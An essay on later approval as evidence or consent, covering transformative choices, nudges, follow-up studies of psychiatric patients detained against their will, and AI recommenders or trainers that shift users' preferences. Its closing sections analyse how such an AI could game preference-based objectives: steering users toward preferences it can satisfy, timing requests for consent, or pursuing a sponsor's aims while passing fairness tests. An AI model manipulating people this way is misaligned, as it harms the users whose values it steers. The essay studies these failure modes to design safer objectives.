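As $m$ rises, approval loses nearly all its value as evidence, but disapproval keeps its full value for as long as anyone still disapproves, because those who disapprove are by definition among the people who judged on the merits. If an act tends to make people like it, one person's objection is therefore much stronger evidence than another's gratitude.

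High approval rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. With these numbers, a 92% approval rate could follow a good act if 20% of people are won over regardless of merit, or a bad act if 90% are. Approval can even be slight evidence against an act if people work harder to win others over when the act is bad. Suppose nobody is won over regardless of merit after a good act, but 90% are after a bad one. Good acts then get approval 90% of the time and bad ones 92%.

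Piano lessons change the person who later judges them, but many people who had a bad teacher or no interest in music never become glad of their lessons. Approval of lessons is therefore still fairly good evidence, even though the lessons helped to cause it. Rawls's patient would endorse any belief that the treatment gave her, so in her case $m$ is 100%. It would also be 100% for a version of Parfit's addictive drug that removed the addict's regret. Grace's approval of her noisy fridge has the same problem if the chatbot could have talked her into almost any fridge. When real patients come to approve of treatment they once refused, somebody therefore has to find out how many would have approved whatever the treatment did for them.

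Anyone who thinks later approval is what makes an act good will reject this reasoning, because they don't treat approval as evidence of some further fact. Harman notes that a theory that equates well-being with satisfied desires would treat later satisfaction this way. But such a theory has no easy answer to the table about Stevie, where each choice produces a person who approves of it, unless it can compare how satisfied the two Stevies would be.

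### What a later self knows

The best reason to defer to a person's later self is still that the later self knows more. Deferring for this reason makes sense when the later self has learned something the earlier self would have counted as a reason. But a person can gain knowledge and new values together, and only the knowledge supports deferring to their later judgment for this reason.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without it and also changes their core preferences or goals. Her main example is becoming a parent. She argues that nobody can know what having a child will be like before they have one, so nobody can make the choice in the usual way, by imagining each possible life and comparing how good they would be. This seems to support the argument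 from later approval, because if only people who have had an experience can judge it, someone who objects beforehand doesn't know what they are objecting to.

In a second paper, *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) replies that people can know a good deal beforehand. She had a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend bring up a baby, and parenthood turned out much as she expected. Even when an experience is unimaginable, other people can say whether it was worth having. She imagines a box and supposes that everyone who opens it reports an amazing experience they can't describe. They all seem to lead more fulfilling lives afterwards, so it is rational to open the box.

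The second piece of evidence matters a great deal because a box that simply made people love boxes would produce the same enthusiastic reports without otherwise improving their lives. Harman also suggests asking people for their reasons. If a mother says that her life is better because otherwise she wouldn't have her son, she may be reporting only her attachment to him. If she can say what she gained, what she lost and what her life would have been like without him, her testimony is much stronger evidence.

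Even a well-informed later self has lived only one of the lives in question. Whether Stevie grows up deaf or with an implant, he will know from experience what that life is like, but this doesn't make him an expert on the comparison his parents have to make. Deferring to later knowledge therefore works much better for the box, where people can compare their lives before and after opening it, than for a choice made in infancy.

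Some people also reject their later self's authority in advance. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If he later asks her to forget all this, his experience of being rich won't obviously have taught him more about justice.

Paul thinks a person has to value a transformative experience for themselves, rather than defer to those who have already been transformed. She suggests choosing such an experience, if at all, out of a wish to discover who one will become. Nobody can have that reason on another person's behalf. The philosopher Akhlaghi argues that there is a moral duty not to interfere when people make themselves through such choices. On this view, the unpredictability of a transformative experience is a reason to leave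 an adult alone, whatever they would say afterwards.

### "As judged by themselves"

Later approval also has a role in public policy. A nudge, such as enrolling workers in a pension scheme unless they opt out, makes people more likely to choose one option while leaving them free to choose another. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

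Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides the cases into three groups:

- People already have a clear preference, and the nudge helps them to satisfy it. A signpost does this for somebody looking for the station.
- People have a problem of self-control, and the nudge helps them to overcome it.
- People would be content with the results of two or more different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards.

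The standard works well in the first two groups. Someone who wants to save but never gets round to it wanted a pension before their employer enrolled them, so the scheme didn't create that wish. In Howard's terms, they would be glad to have been enrolled and sorry if they hadn't been. Sunstein says that in the third group the standard doesn't give a single answer without further work.

In a passage quoted by Collins in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he acknowledges that people whose preference comes entirely from how the choice was presented will be happy, and possibly grateful, after the nudge. He adds that the same can be true of people who had a different preference to begin with and did not want to be nudged.

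The difficulty is greatest for choices that change a person's life. Paul and Sunstein raised it in 2019, and their *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) concludes that the standard is indeterminate for transformative choices, because people might be happy with their decision either way. They suggest that looking directly at people's welfare may settle some of these cases, though it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared. Assessing welfare directly would also give up much of the standard's appeal, since the standard was supposed to let people judge their own welfare.

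The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed a different test. He accepts that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values, and he looks instead at the values they hold at different times in their lives, giving each a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nudge would lead Ivan into a religious community. His present self gives that life a 2, and his later self in the community would give it a 9. If nobody nudges him, he will keep his present values and give his life a 6 throughout. When the later self has weight $w$ and the present self has the rest, the nudge passes if

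$$2(1 - w) + 9w > 6$$

which means when $w$ is more than 4/7. With equal weights it fails, 5.5 to 6.

This improves on asking only the later Ivan, because his present objection now counts. But it requires the same comparison between different selves as real-time reward, and with equal weights, a nudge that made him an even more enthusiastic convert, rating his new life a 20, would pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettigrew has proposed a way to put the selves on a common scale, but whether any such method succeeds is an open question. Paul also objects that the general approach treats a person's future selves like other people whose interests have to be balanced, whereas someone facing such a choice is troubled because the stranger who results will be them.

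## Patients asked afterwards about treatment against their will

Psychiatric hospitals hold and treat some people who refuse treatment. Psychiatrists have often defended this by saying that patients are glad of it once they recover, and researchers have tested that claim by asking patients.

### The thank-you theory

Civil commitment is the legal power to keep someone in a psychiatric hospital without their agreement. In 1975 the psychiatrist Alan Stone defended it with what he called the "thank you theory". According to a review of his monograph by Jonas Robitscher, Stone wanted to leave dangerous behaviour to the criminal law and to commit people only when they could expect a benefit, for which they might later say thank you. He set these conditions:

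- The patient has a serious mental illness that doctors can diagnose reliably.
- The patient's refusal is incompetent, meaning that they are unable to make the decision properly.
- The patient can reasonably expect treatment in a decent institution.

Stone then asks whether a reasonable person as ill as the patient would give up some freedom in that institution for the results its treatment usually achieves.

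The theory is named for the patient's thanks, but this test concerns an imagined reasonable person. A patient may never be grateful for treatment that a reasonable person would accept. *Parens Patriae Considerations in the Commitment Process* spells out the assumption that connects the patient's thanks to the test, which is that the patient's incompetence is temporary. If it is, the patient can be asked about the treatment after regaining competence.

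Stone's criteria would not have put many more people in hospital. *An empirical comparison of the stone and dangerousness criteria for civil commitment* found that 32 of the 35 patients who met the criteria could already be committed under Massachusetts law, so his theory mainly offered a different reason for committing them.

### How many patients change their minds

Gardner and colleagues (1999), in *Patients’ Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, interviewed 293 voluntary and 140 involuntary patients at two American hospitals within two days of admission. They interviewed 270 of the 433 again about a month after discharge. Most of those 270 answered the question about needing hospitalization both times.

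| View at admission | Patients | Later said they had needed hospital | Later said they had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't need to be here" | 64 | 33 | 31 |
| "I need to be here" | 198 | 189 | 9 |

Of the people who changed their minds, 33 came to think they had needed hospital and 9 came to think they hadn't. If people had just been answering inconsistently, the two numbers would have been about equal.

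Those 33 are 52% of the patients who first denied needing hospital, but some of that group had gone in voluntarily. Stone's theory is about committed patients, and only 39% of those in the group changed their minds. Patients who objected more firmly at the start were also less likely to change their minds. Of those who felt coerced, 44% did, compared with 72% of those who didn't feel coerced. Only eight of the 23 who denied both needing hospital and having a mental illness changed their minds.

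Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2010) report the largest set of figures in *Patients' views of involuntary hospital admission after 1 and 3 months*. They interviewed 2,326 involuntary patients in 11 European countries within a week of admission, and again one month and three months after admission. At the later interviews, patients rated whether their admission had been right, from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). The researchers counted any score above 5 as "right".

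| Country | Right, after 1 month | Right, after 3 months | Still in hospital at 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 71% | 86% | 5% |
| Slovakia | 67% | 69% | 61% |
| Sweden | 58% | 46% | 37% |
| England | 47% | 54% | 50% |
| Bulgaria | 45% | 58% | 75% |
| Lithuania | 39% | 51% | 81% |
| All 11 countries | 55% | 63% | 50% |

The remaining 37% at three months include the 11% of patients who chose the exact midpoint, so about a quarter of patients clearly thought their admission had been wrong.

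The English figures come from two hospitals in east London. In a linked study at 20 other English hospitals, 45% of patients thought after one month that their admission was right, and 50% thought so after three months. The same researchers interviewed 396 patients a year after admission, including some from east London, and 40% thought it was right. These were not all the same people as before, so the lower figure doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind back, but it doesn't support the idea that approval keeps growing with time.

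The patient characteristics that Priebe and colleagues measured, including diagnosis and symptoms, don't explain the differences between countries. Patients' views were most favourable in Slovakia and Germany, where the law protects patients relatively well, and least favourable in England, where it protects them least. The researchers stress that this comparison is speculative. Patients in some countries may also tend to give higher ratings. Either way, an approval rate reflects more than how many patients needed treatment.

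### Needing treatment, being grateful and accepting force

Patients can agree that they needed treatment without being grateful for it, and even those who are grateful can still think that nobody should have forced it on them.

Gardner and colleagues found the first of these gaps. Many patients changed their minds about needing hospital, but on average they felt just as coerced as before, thought the process no fairer, and reported the same emotions about being admitted. The researchers therefore consider "thank you" a somewhat misleading name. A better mood probably doesn't explain the change either, since it should have improved all the patients' answers. In a study by Eriksson and Westrin, described in *Coercion in psychiatric care*, 51% of committed patients and 38% of voluntary patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person during their care.

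The European question asks only whether it was right that the patient was admitted, so it doesn't separate treatment from force. Someone could answer 10 and still believe that a doctor with more patience would have persuaded them to go voluntarily. Katsakou and colleagues looked at patients' reasons and found a group who were ambivalent in this way. These patients believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had prevented further harm, but thought that less coercive care in the community or a shorter voluntary stay might have been enough.

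The use of force may also affect what patients later think of their admission. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 1,353 patients in ten European countries. After three months, 57.7% of those given forced medication approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the others. This is only a correlation, since the medicated group may have been those who objected most strongly to being there. Seclusion and physical restraint made no clear difference.

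Some patients approve of having been treated by force. One patient in *Experiences with legally mandated treatment in patients with schizophrenia*, a review of interview studies, says compulsion made them take tablets they needed but didn't want. In an early study described by Gardner and colleagues, Kane and others asked patients whether they should have been committed, and the answers were more favourable to commitment near discharge. But Kane's team had chosen 35 patients because they objected strongly, and extreme answers tend to become milder when people are asked again, whatever has happened in between.

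Anorexia is perhaps the best case for the thank-you theory, because refusing food can kill someone who would later have wanted to live. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young patients are grateful afterwards for compulsory treatment, particularly if they have good relationships with their carers and the treatment team. Adults with a long illness seem more divided. Over half the participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had received formal compulsory treatment. Participants viewed inpatient care negatively overall, but many acknowledged in retrospect that it had been necessary.

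### Who answers, and where they are when they answer

Priebe and colleagues interviewed only half of the 4,651 eligible patients at the start. Of the rest, 728 had absconded or left hospital, 771 were too unwell and 826 refused. By three months, the researchers had usable answers from 1,497 people. The table below, which is not from their paper, shows how the overall approval rate would change if the patients who didn't answer viewed their admission less favourably than those who did.

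| Approval among the missing people | Approval among the 2,326 first interviewed | Approval among all 4,651 eligible |
|---|---|---|
| The same, 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Half as high | 52% | 42% |
| None | 41% | 20% |

The last row is an extreme case. The patients who dropped out resembled the others in age, sex, diagnosis and a few other respects, which is mildly reassuring. But people who abscond or refuse to talk to researchers could easily view their treatment less favourably than those who stay and answer, and the difference would not have to be enormous to turn the favourable majority into a minority.

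Dropouts could account for the entire rise from 55% to 63%. The published percentages imply that about 950 people thought their admission was right at each interview, while the number who didn't fell from about 780 to about 550. Those 230 people may all have dropped out, or some may have changed their minds while some earlier approvers dropped out. Dropouts can't fully explain the rise at the Bulgarian site, which kept 93% of its participants for three months. Approval there rose from 45% to 58%, but it would have reached only 48% if the sole change had been the loss of 19 disapproving answers.

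Patients may also say what they think the hospital wants to hear. Beck and Golowka (1988), in *A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory*, reinterviewed 60 patients at discharge. Just under 40 of them were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being in hospital, and 15 of these now found it helpful. But a patient about to go home has a reason to sound cooperative. An inpatient quoted in *Exploring the initial experience of hospitalisation to an acute psychiatric ward* said refusing could mean months locked up and a forced injection, so "I swallow the tablet and bite me tongue".

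Gardner and colleagues reduced this pressure by waiting until patients were home, introducing the interviewers as researchers, and promising confidentiality. In the European study, half the patients were still in hospital at the one-month interview. But approval at that interview was highest in Italy, where only 5% were still in hospital, so high approval doesn't depend on patients being on the ward when asked.

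### Making peace with what is done

Even an honest answer to an independent interviewer may partly reflect that the admission is over and nobody can undo it. In one of the experiments that the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, photography students chose which of two of their own prints to keep. Those whose choice was final came to like their print more than those who could still exchange it did. People who predicted their feelings did not expect this difference.

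Former patients are in a similar position to the students who couldn't exchange their prints, although a month in a locked ward is very different from giving up a photograph. While patients are detained, they can still try to get out, and keeping in mind everything that is wrong with being there helps them try. Afterwards, they can't change what happened, and the memory may be easier to live with if they believe the detention was necessary. Some of the 33 patients who decided that they had needed hospital may have done so for this reason.

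If patients came to approve of their treatment only because they couldn't undo it, though, they should also make peace with the coercion, which they can't undo either. Gardner and colleagues found no sign of this. Researchers could also interview patients shortly before and after their last chance to appeal. If approval rose sharply after the deadline while symptoms stayed the same, adaptation would be a better explanation than recovery.

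### Whether consent can come afterwards

Some philosophers treat later approval as a kind of consent, not only as evidence that treatment was justified. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for their own welfare. Such an act appears to violate the person's right to be left alone, but she argues that actual consent can justify it. As Van De Veer (1979) quotes her condition in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, the person can consent explicitly before or after the interference, or it is enough that they would consent afterwards if asked or told a relevant fact.

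Carter excludes consent that the interference itself produced, as when someone brainwashes a person into approving. The rule is awkward for psychiatry, where treatment is supposed to change how the patient thinks. Suppose a drug ends a woman's delusion that her food is poisoned, and as a result she approves of having been made to take it. If the exclusion covers her approval, hardly any recovered patient's later consent counts. If it doesn't, Carter needs to explain how the drug differs from brainwashing.

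Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, suggests in answer that brainwashing bypasses a person's rational faculties, whereas someone pulled back from an unsafe bridge can still reason about whether to accept the rescue. He leaves the details open. The drug is a hard case because it changes the woman's mind without giving her reasons, yet may restore her ability to weigh them. Gardner's results help somewhat, because the patients who changed their minds about needing hospital generally still objected to the coercion. This suggests that they judged the two separately and that treatment had not simply made them approve of everything.

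Van De Veer's main objection is that a woman who has a right to refuse treatment in January keeps it until she gives it up, and it is mysterious how agreeing in March could mean she had given it up in January. Chwang replies that to consent is to not mind, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this after the event. For example, a graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's and only then asked permission. Chwang had no particular wish to be cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so. Chwang's account explains well how later consent can end a grievance, but it is less clear that it shows the student was entitled to cite the draft before asking.

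On this view, consent is also different from gratitude. Van De Veer imagines a gang that knocks you out, so you miss a flight that then explodes. You would be glad to have missed it, but the gang still wronged you. Chwang agrees, because you might be glad and still demand compensation. By the same reasoning, a former patient who believes they needed to be in hospital but would sue the hospital if they could has not consented. The follow-up questions described above don't cover this, so a 63% approval rate doesn't show that 63% of patients consented afterwards.

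Tziporah Kasachkoff raises the problem of people who keep changing their minds. Someone whose illness comes and goes may approve of treatment whenever they are well and object whenever they are ill. Chwang points out that people also change their minds before an intervention, and that nobody thinks this makes prior consent worthless. He doesn't settle which verdict should count, but he thinks a person's view can carry more weight if they were calmer, better informed or more rational when they held it.

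He also concedes that refusing sex at the time outweighs agreeing to it afterwards, and suggests that sexual relations need special rules. Holding somebody down for an injection also invades their body, so a defender of forced treatment has to explain why the patient's refusal counts for less. The usual answer is that the patient was too ill to decide, but then the justification rests mainly on the patient's incapacity, and the later consent adds little to it.

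The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whom Gardner and colleagues quote, thinks later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. But if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, he takes that as a sign that doctors were right not to give the refusal too much weight. Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* argues that interfering with someone whose judgement is impaired can be justified even if they later condemn it, as long as nobody knew at the time that they would, but that their condemnation makes it wrong to interfere again. Applied to psychiatry, this would mean that a recovered patient's verdict matters most in deciding what to do if they fall ill again.

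### Acting on a prediction

A doctor who commits a patient can only predict that the patient will later consent. Van De Veer objects that the patient might be struck by lightning before consenting. Chwang answers that a reasonable expectation of consent may be enough, and that prior consent is uncertain too, since someone could mislead a surgeon about whether a patient had agreed. But a surgeon with doubts can ask the patient before operating, which wouldn't settle whether a patient who now refuses treatment will consent later.

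The prediction also has to be accurate. Chwang thinks we can be fairly confident about the person on the unsafe bridge, but Gardner's figures suggest that a doctor who predicts a change of mind in committed patients who deny needing hospital will be wrong more often than right. Even if 63% of patients will later approve, a doctor who treats that as everyone's consent overrides the refusals of the other 37% because of an approval they will never give. Those patients also lose the protection of being able to withhold consent, since they have no control over what someone else predicts about them.

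Hospitals could be held to their predictions by paying them according to how many patients approve afterwards. Suppose a hospital commits 100 people who all need treatment equally. Half belong to a group in which 80% will approve, and half to a group in which 40% will. These numbers are invented, but Priebe and colleagues found less favourable views among women, people living alone and people with schizophrenia.

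| What the hospital does | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Treats all 100 | 60% |
| Turns away the less approving group | 80% |
| Treats all 100, and commits 50 more people who don't need it but of whom 90% will approve | 70% |
| Treats all 100, but loses touch with half of those who disapprove | 75% |

None of these improvements in the score helps a patient. The hospital could also press patients to express approval before discharging them, or keep telling them how ill they had been until they agreed. Kinder treatment might also raise the score, but it would probably cost the hospital more than losing a few addresses.

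Approval rates are more useful when independent researchers collect them and nobody's income depends on the result. Researchers would also need to interview people whom doctors considered committing but sent home, a group that none of these surveys included. If those people are just as glad to have been left alone, the committed patients' approval is no reason to prefer commitment.

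## An AI trainer that nudges Diana to exercise

Many people accept mild pressure because they expect to be grateful for it later, though few would accept a forced injection because a doctor predicts they will be grateful. Someone who hires a personal trainer expects to be pushed on days when they would rather stay home. Carroll and colleagues imagine an AI in this role. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. The trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

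| What the trainer does | Tired Diana's rating | Energised Diana's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Nudges her | −100 | 100 |

These are Bob's ratings with the labels changed, and Diana moves between her two states exactly as he does. Real-time reward therefore favours nudging her at every step if the horizon is at least three, and final reward favours it at any horizon. Yet many people who condemn Bob's recommender would approve of Diana's trainer. Carroll and colleagues partly share this reaction. In their rough assessments, constant influence is undesirable for Bob but hard to assess for Diana, because she may be right not to want anyone to bother her.

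### Why no general formula separates Diana from Bob

If a general rule uses only the ratings, the transitions and the do-nothing action, it can't make inaction the best plan for Bob and nudging the best plan for Diana. If we rename natural Bob "tired Diana", influenced Bob "energised Diana" and conspiracy videos "nudges", every possible course of events in his case becomes one in hers, with the same ratings at every step. The rule must therefore give both courses of events the same score.

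Carroll and colleagues call this problem unidentifiability. Even if each case has exactly one right answer, the mathematical structure may not be enough to find it. They imagine a combined problem that starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and conclude that if the right answers differ, any objective will go wrong in at least one of the two. However, an objective could avoid this by scoring Bob by his natural preferences and Diana by her energised ones. They accept that a designer can do this by hand for simple examples. But a social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody can write a separate rule for every case.

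### Whether the model leaves something out

An obvious objection is that the model omits the facts that matter. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, exercise is good for people, and Diana probably chose to install the trainer. Diana's −100 and Bob's −100 also come from different people, so they may not reflect equally strong objections. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete model, but they answer that including every morally relevant fact would be very difficult in practice. A system could therefore easily learn the same ratings in two cases that call for different treatment.

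*Constructive Alignment* tracks beliefs separately from preferences and proposes a constraint called epistemic integrity. For each belief that shapes a person's preferences, the expected factual error must not grow from one step to the next. This constraint distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's because conspiracy videos violate it and an honest nudge to exercise doesn't.

But it is easy to construct another pair, such as Diana and Julia, a courier whose delivery app nudges her to take evening shifts. Julia is tired and wants the evening off, but once she is out on her bike, she enjoys the pace and wants the app to keep nudging her. Suppose her ratings are the same as Diana's and the app never lies to her. Some people who approve of Diana's trainer will still object to Julia's app, perhaps because the company profits from her change of mind or because she sees less of her children. A designer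 can add those facts too, but must first notice that they matter and then decide how they should affect the score. So the reply is right about Bob and Diana, but it replaces the search for a formula with a long series of moral judgements.

One could also deny that Diana's preferences change, since she may want to be fit throughout and just be tired. Carroll and colleagues concede that this isn't obviously a true change of preference, but a cognitive state covers tiredness as well as preferences. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences more finely, into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. A nudge may support one of Diana's lasting commitments against a passing want, while conspiracy videos probably conflict with what natural Bob values. This plausibly explains why people judge the cases differently.

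Turning the explanation into a safe objective is harder. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting the total conflict between a person's layers over time. Some of its suggested measures are symmetric, so they show how much the layers disagree but not which one should change. A trainer using such a measure could reduce the conflict by persuading Diana that fitness doesn't matter, much as Alice's assistant soothed away her health worries.

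### Agreement between every possible Diana

A plan fails unambiguous desirability, the test that ruled out the pep talks, if any possible Diana rates it below inaction. The following totals for seven evenings are not in Carroll and colleagues' paper.

| Plan | By tired Diana's preferences | By energised Diana's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | 70 | −700 |
| Nudge once | −40 | −500 |
| Nudge every evening | −700 | 700 |

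A single nudge fails the test because it lowers the total from 70 to −40 by tired Diana's preferences. It would fail even if she rated a nudge at 9, one point below being left alone. The test compares plans only within one set of preferences, so it doesn't have to put two selves' preferences on a common scale. But for the same reason, it can't weigh one self's slight objection against a large benefit to the other. The test removes the incentive to steer Bob and Diana, and this defeats the trainer's purpose of getting Diana to exercise.

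Some influence does pass the test. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI can either do nothing or persuade Taylor to choose one of the careers. Taylor would prefer either career to staying stuck, and would still think so after becoming a cook or a teacher, so persuasion towards either career passes. Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement, Pareto efficiency, which excludes a plan if another plan is at least as good by every set of preferences and better by at least one. This rules out leaving Taylor stuck. *Constructive Alignment* therefore slightly overstates its point when it says that inaction always satisfies the combined test, though it is right that the test will often recommend inaction in practice.

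Taylor's case also shows how an agent could pass the test while steering someone for its own ends. If a teaching college paid the developer for each new student, the AI could always recommend teaching and still pass, because no possible Taylor would prefer to have stayed stuck.

Repeating the test later creates another loophole. Suppose an agent has irreversibly changed someone in a way their original self rejected. The whole plan would have failed a test at the start. But if the designer now tests only the preferences the person could still come to have, the test leaves out the original ones, and a plan to continue the influence may pass.

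Pettigrew's weighting of a person's values at different times allows a less strict condition. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the person's weighted judgement must favour the nudge both before and after it. Suppose tired Diana gives her energised self a weight of $w$ and her present self $1-w$. The nudge scores $200w - 100$ and inaction scores $10 - 110w$, so she accepts the nudge if $w$ is above about 35%. Bob's threshold is the same, but natural Bob might give his future conspiracy-theorist self no weight.

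The weights could therefore separate the two cases, because they are an additional fact about each person. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the weights are separate from the ratings, since natural Bob's rating of conspiracy content may already reflect how much he cares about becoming a happy conspiracy theorist. An agent could also try to change the weights. A trainer that kept telling Diana that her energised self was the real Diana might get her to accept the nudges without making her like them more.

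### The Diana who would have existed without the trainer

Another way to stop an agent from choosing its own judge is to use the preferences the person would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues write this objective as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\sum_{\theta}\mathbb{P}(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(e_t)$$

At each step, the objective averages the ratings the person would give in each cognitive state they might have been in if the AI had done nothing, weighted by the probability of each state. Without the trainer, Diana stays tired, so a nudge scores −100 and inaction scores 10. Without the recommender, Bob stays in his natural state and the scores are the same, so the objective removes the incentive to steer either of them.

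The result changes if Diana sometimes gets off the couch by herself. If she would be energised on 40% of days without the trainer, a nudge scores −20 and inaction −34, so the trainer nudges her every day, however tired she is. At 30%, a nudge scores −40 and inaction −23, so it never nudges her, even when she is energised and wants it to. These figures are not in the paper. The threshold is again about 35%, because the share of days on which she would have been energised takes the place of Pettigrew's weight. The trainer can't adapt to how she feels on a given day, because the objective doesn't depend on her actual state.

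It also can't give her any credit for becoming someone she wouldn't have become alone, and it doesn't always prevent steering, as Derek's case showed. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter objective that allows only policies under which the person's cognitive states develop as they would if the AI did nothing. This keeps the AI from steering Derek, but it also prohibits every nudge to Diana and any other teaching that changes how a person evaluates things.

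Diana's baseline isn't neutral either, because without the trainer she goes on scrolling, and another company's recommender may be keeping her on the couch. If so, an objective that protects the way she would develop without the trainer also protects the recommender's effects. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's current course involves harm such as addiction, and that intervening may be necessary to preserve their agency.

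Its proposal for bounded influence allows some change and lets the designer choose the baseline, which for an educational system might be a human tutor. It limits how far the person's expected preferences under the AI can be from those under the baseline, both at any one step and in total. Suppose tired Diana counts as 0, energised Diana as 1, and the baseline is inaction. A total limit of 30 then allows 30 nudges, but it would also allow Bob's recommender to show 30 conspiracy videos. If the baseline were instead a human trainer who nudged Diana every day, an AI that did the same would use up none of the limit. Whether the limit treats the two cases differently therefore depends mostly on the designer's choice of baseline.

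Comparing expected preferences can also miss a lot of influence. If a recommender pushes half of its politically moderate users to each extreme, their average position doesn't change. With preferences measured as positions on a line, the proposed formula counts this as no influence.

### Permission given in advance

Suppose that one Sunday, before the trainer has ever nudged her, Diana tells it to nudge her on weekday evenings and to ignore her if she complains. Her request seems to be a good reason to nudge her on Tuesday, and it doesn't apply to Bob, who never asked for conspiracy videos. The two cases can have identical ratings from Monday onwards, even though only Diana agreed beforehand.

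People already make arrangements like this. Carroll and colleagues mention commitment devices and the economist Thomas Schelling's work on how people enforce rules on themselves, sometimes with outside help. They add that an AI can credibly commit to carrying out a plan, provided the user can't switch it off. But they point out that this literature deals with cases where the right course is clear. It is less helpful when a person's different selves really disagree about what is good.

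Advance consent doesn't show which of a person's selves may bind the other. If influenced Bob gives permission and later returns to his natural state, that permission would allow the recommender to convert him again. This is the same lock-in that initial reward produces, except that influenced Bob has consented to it. Anyone who accepts Diana's instruction but rejects Bob's permission needs a reason to trust Diana on that Sunday more than influenced Bob. One possible reason is that no agent had changed her before she gave the instruction.

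Requiring consent would allow the trainer to steer Diana only in ways she asked for, but it wouldn't remove the trainer's incentive to steer her. It would also prohibit helping people who would never ask, such as somebody who has never enjoyed exercise and can't imagine doing so. And it would give the trainer a reason to ask for consent when Diana is most likely to agree. For example, the trainer could offer a free week and then ask for a year's permission just after her best workout.

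A designer could reduce this problem by asking Diana for permission before the trainer has influenced her, making that permission expire, and letting her withdraw it with a day's delay. The delay would stop her from cancelling just because she was tired one evening, but would still let her cancel if she had really changed her mind. This works only if the trainer doesn't use the extra day to talk her out of cancelling.

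### Learning how the change came about

Consent given after the event has the problems discussed in connection with psychiatric patients, but a person could also be asked how they came to have a desire, which is the subject of the philosopher John Christman's historical account of autonomy. In his 1991 paper "Autonomy and Personal History", a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. The person's reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing can have inhibited it. In his later work, the test is whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when reflecting on its history, and their reaction must be stable across a variety of conditions.

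The two versions may give different results for Diana. She resists the nudges at the time. If resisting a nudge means resisting the change it brings about, this counts against her new enthusiasm on the earlier version. On the later version, she might learn exactly when and why the trainer nudged her and be quite comfortable with it. Bob might react differently if he learned that the recommender converted him because conspiracy theorists watch longer. But he might say that the company's motives don't matter, because it showed him the truth.

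The model's two states make it hard to test whether approval is stable. One step of inaction returns both Bob and Diana to states in which they reject the influence, so neither approval lasts through even a short break. A fairer test would ask Diana in a state the model leaves out, such as a morning when she has slept well and hasn't just exercised, and ask Bob after a month without the videos. Their answers would be better evidence than the ratings people give right after the agent has changed them, because the answers would depend less on its continuing influence.

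Disclosure discourages methods that people would reject if they knew about them, but it doesn't remove the incentive to steer. Suppose an agent influences people at every step, and a share $q$ of them still approve once they learn how. Those who approve rate each step at 100, and the rest return to their original preferences and rate it at −100. The average score per step is $200q - 100$, compared with 10 for inaction. Steering therefore scores higher than inaction when more than 55% of people still approve, which gives the agent a reason to make its methods seem acceptable. For example, it could teach Bob that people recognize the truth only after a shock, so that he approves of his own conversion when he learns how it happened.

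The test can also rule out influence that did someone a lot of good. A man whose sister tricked him into visiting a clinic may be glad to be sober and still resent being tricked. Christman's account concerns whether the man's desires are his own, so it needn't imply that he would be better off drinking. But a designer who used the test as a limit on an agent would forbid the trick.

### Legitimate change and the role of the agent

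Leaving Diana alone may not be harmless, even though it is the cautious choice in most of these tests. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable and that some changes to them are legitimate while others aren't, so AI systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, she treats this as a central problem for AI alignment because AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values develop. An assistant that kept Diana exactly as she was to avoid manipulating her could prevent a legitimate change in her values.

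This explains what is wrong with always choosing inaction, but a designer still has to decide which changes are legitimate. Learning is the easiest case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses assistants that aim for what a person would want if they were better informed. If tired Diana has just forgotten how much better she feels after a workout, the trainer can remind her, and her informed preference may be to go. Bob's informed preference is presumably to avoid conspiracy videos. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution, since people's values can also change through drift, deliberate choice or a transforming experience. The new values are then no better informed than the old ones, so the designer can't choose between them on that basis.

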